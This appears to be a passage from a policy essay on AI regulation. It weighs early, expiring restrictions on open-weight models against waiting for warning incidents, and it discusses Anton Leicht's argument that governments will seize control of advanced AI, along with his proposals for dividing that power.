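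The public may also be more willing to act early than Alexander thinks. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, who preferred mandatory safeguards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21 per cent. They also preferred safeguards to no regulation. But the institute campaigns for AI regulation, and voters gave up nothing by agreeing with a pollster, so the poll doesn't show that they would accept a slower or more expensive service.

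### Acting early with an expiry date

The alternative is to restrict a capability before anyone has used it for serious harm, and to have the restriction expire automatically. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a version of this for open weights. Its author would like open models to stay a year or two behind the best closed ones. If they seemed likely to catch up, the author would require a period of "responsible disclosure" before developers published the weights, so that people could use the model to improve their defences.

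A temporary restriction works only if defenders use the time it gives them and legislators then let it end. It fails if defenders need 30 months to prepare for a threat and the law lasts four months. It also fails if legislators renew the law out of habit, as Congress repeatedly did with the Patriot Act.

Suppose campaigners could pass the rewritten gate now. It is worth +0.49 points to the person who mainly fears misuse and +0.03 to the person who mainly fears concentrated power. If they wait, suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of a warning in time, after which a frightened government imposes the original secret gate, worth +0.34 to the first person and −0.42 to the second. Waiting is then worth about +0.27 to the first and −0.34 to the second. Both should prefer to pass the rewritten gate now, and the second person gains more by not waiting.

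Alexander's point about political capital still matters. If the campaign had only a one-in-ten chance of success, trying would add 0.02 points for the first person and 0.04 for the second. If the same effort could achieve more elsewhere, he would be right to save it.

Supporters of an early law also have to persuade people before there are victims, so it matters who proposes the law. In a June 2026 poll of 1,690 US adults, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43.3 per cent thought that rules proposed by AI companies were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9.1 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

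### Shaping the control that is coming

Neither choice is realistic if the government will take control anyway. In *Locked Down* (August 2026), Anton Leicht expects this. He argues that states have absorbed earlier military technologies, and that AI is easier to control than encryption was because it depends on a few large data centres, heavy investment and the government's goodwill. Once in control, a government could use the best AI to monitor everyone else's chips and software and keep its lead.

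Leicht thinks the process has begun without anyone planning it. He says officials stopped Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing and told OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models for a while. The NSA doesn't need a legal veto to delay a release, since it can take longer over its tests. Officials often reverse part of an intervention, but Leicht expects some of each one to remain.

He therefore wants to divide the state's power before it grows. Civilian agencies should stay involved, because once the important information is classified, intelligence agencies can claim that only they are competent to act. The law should protect whistleblowers. An investigator modelled on the agency that examines US transport accidents could demand evidence after an AI incident but would have no power to regulate. Independent evaluators should become so good at testing models that the government has little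 excuse to do all the testing in secret. He points to METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face.

Leicht also wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, even if a later one would be better written. He cites the Patriot Act, which Congress passed hurriedly after the September 11 attacks, as a warning that late legislation can give the executive more power. This is the best argument against Alexander's advice, because a public that wants action after a small disaster may also accept a badly designed gatekeeper.

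Leicht's prediction is less certain than he suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave only a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030, though informal pressure might not count as a restriction. The August framework also exempts open models, which counts against his prediction. Leicht can explain such retreats as temporary, which makes his theory difficult to test. Later events mostly fit the theory. For example, the Commerce Department's bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it to issue the November chip rule, according to The Vanguard USA.

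His remedies depend on officials who would rather not have the job, and he admits that none of these remedies would stop a government determined to take control. They help against careless or frightened officials, but much less when the only capable enforcer wants the power. Civilian agencies can also lose their independence, as reports about the US testing centre in November suggested.

### Choosing between the rules

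Waiting is defensible for hacking with open models, because attacks are frequent enough to give warnings and victims can usually recover. The case for waiting is weaker for attacks that could shut down hospitals or power grids for weeks, because the attack that serves as the first warning could kill many people.

For pathogens, a government should restrict a dangerous model before anyone publishes it, since it may get no warning and can't recall the weights. It should fund defences at the same time and set the restriction to end only when they are likely to be ready. If that takes 30 months, someone who mainly fears concentrated power will probably be worse off under the restriction. Legislators should admit this instead of calling the restriction temporary while planning to renew it.

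When the enforcer is the actor people fear, someone who mainly fears concentrated power should not support a gate without independent approvers. Someone who mainly fears misuse may reasonably support such a gate, and further analysis of m and c will not settle that disagreement.

When a model is dangerous and the government is untrustworthy, erring on the side of delaying the model is safer only while voters and courts can still end the delay. Once they can't, the case for giving the government the power to delay models is much weaker.
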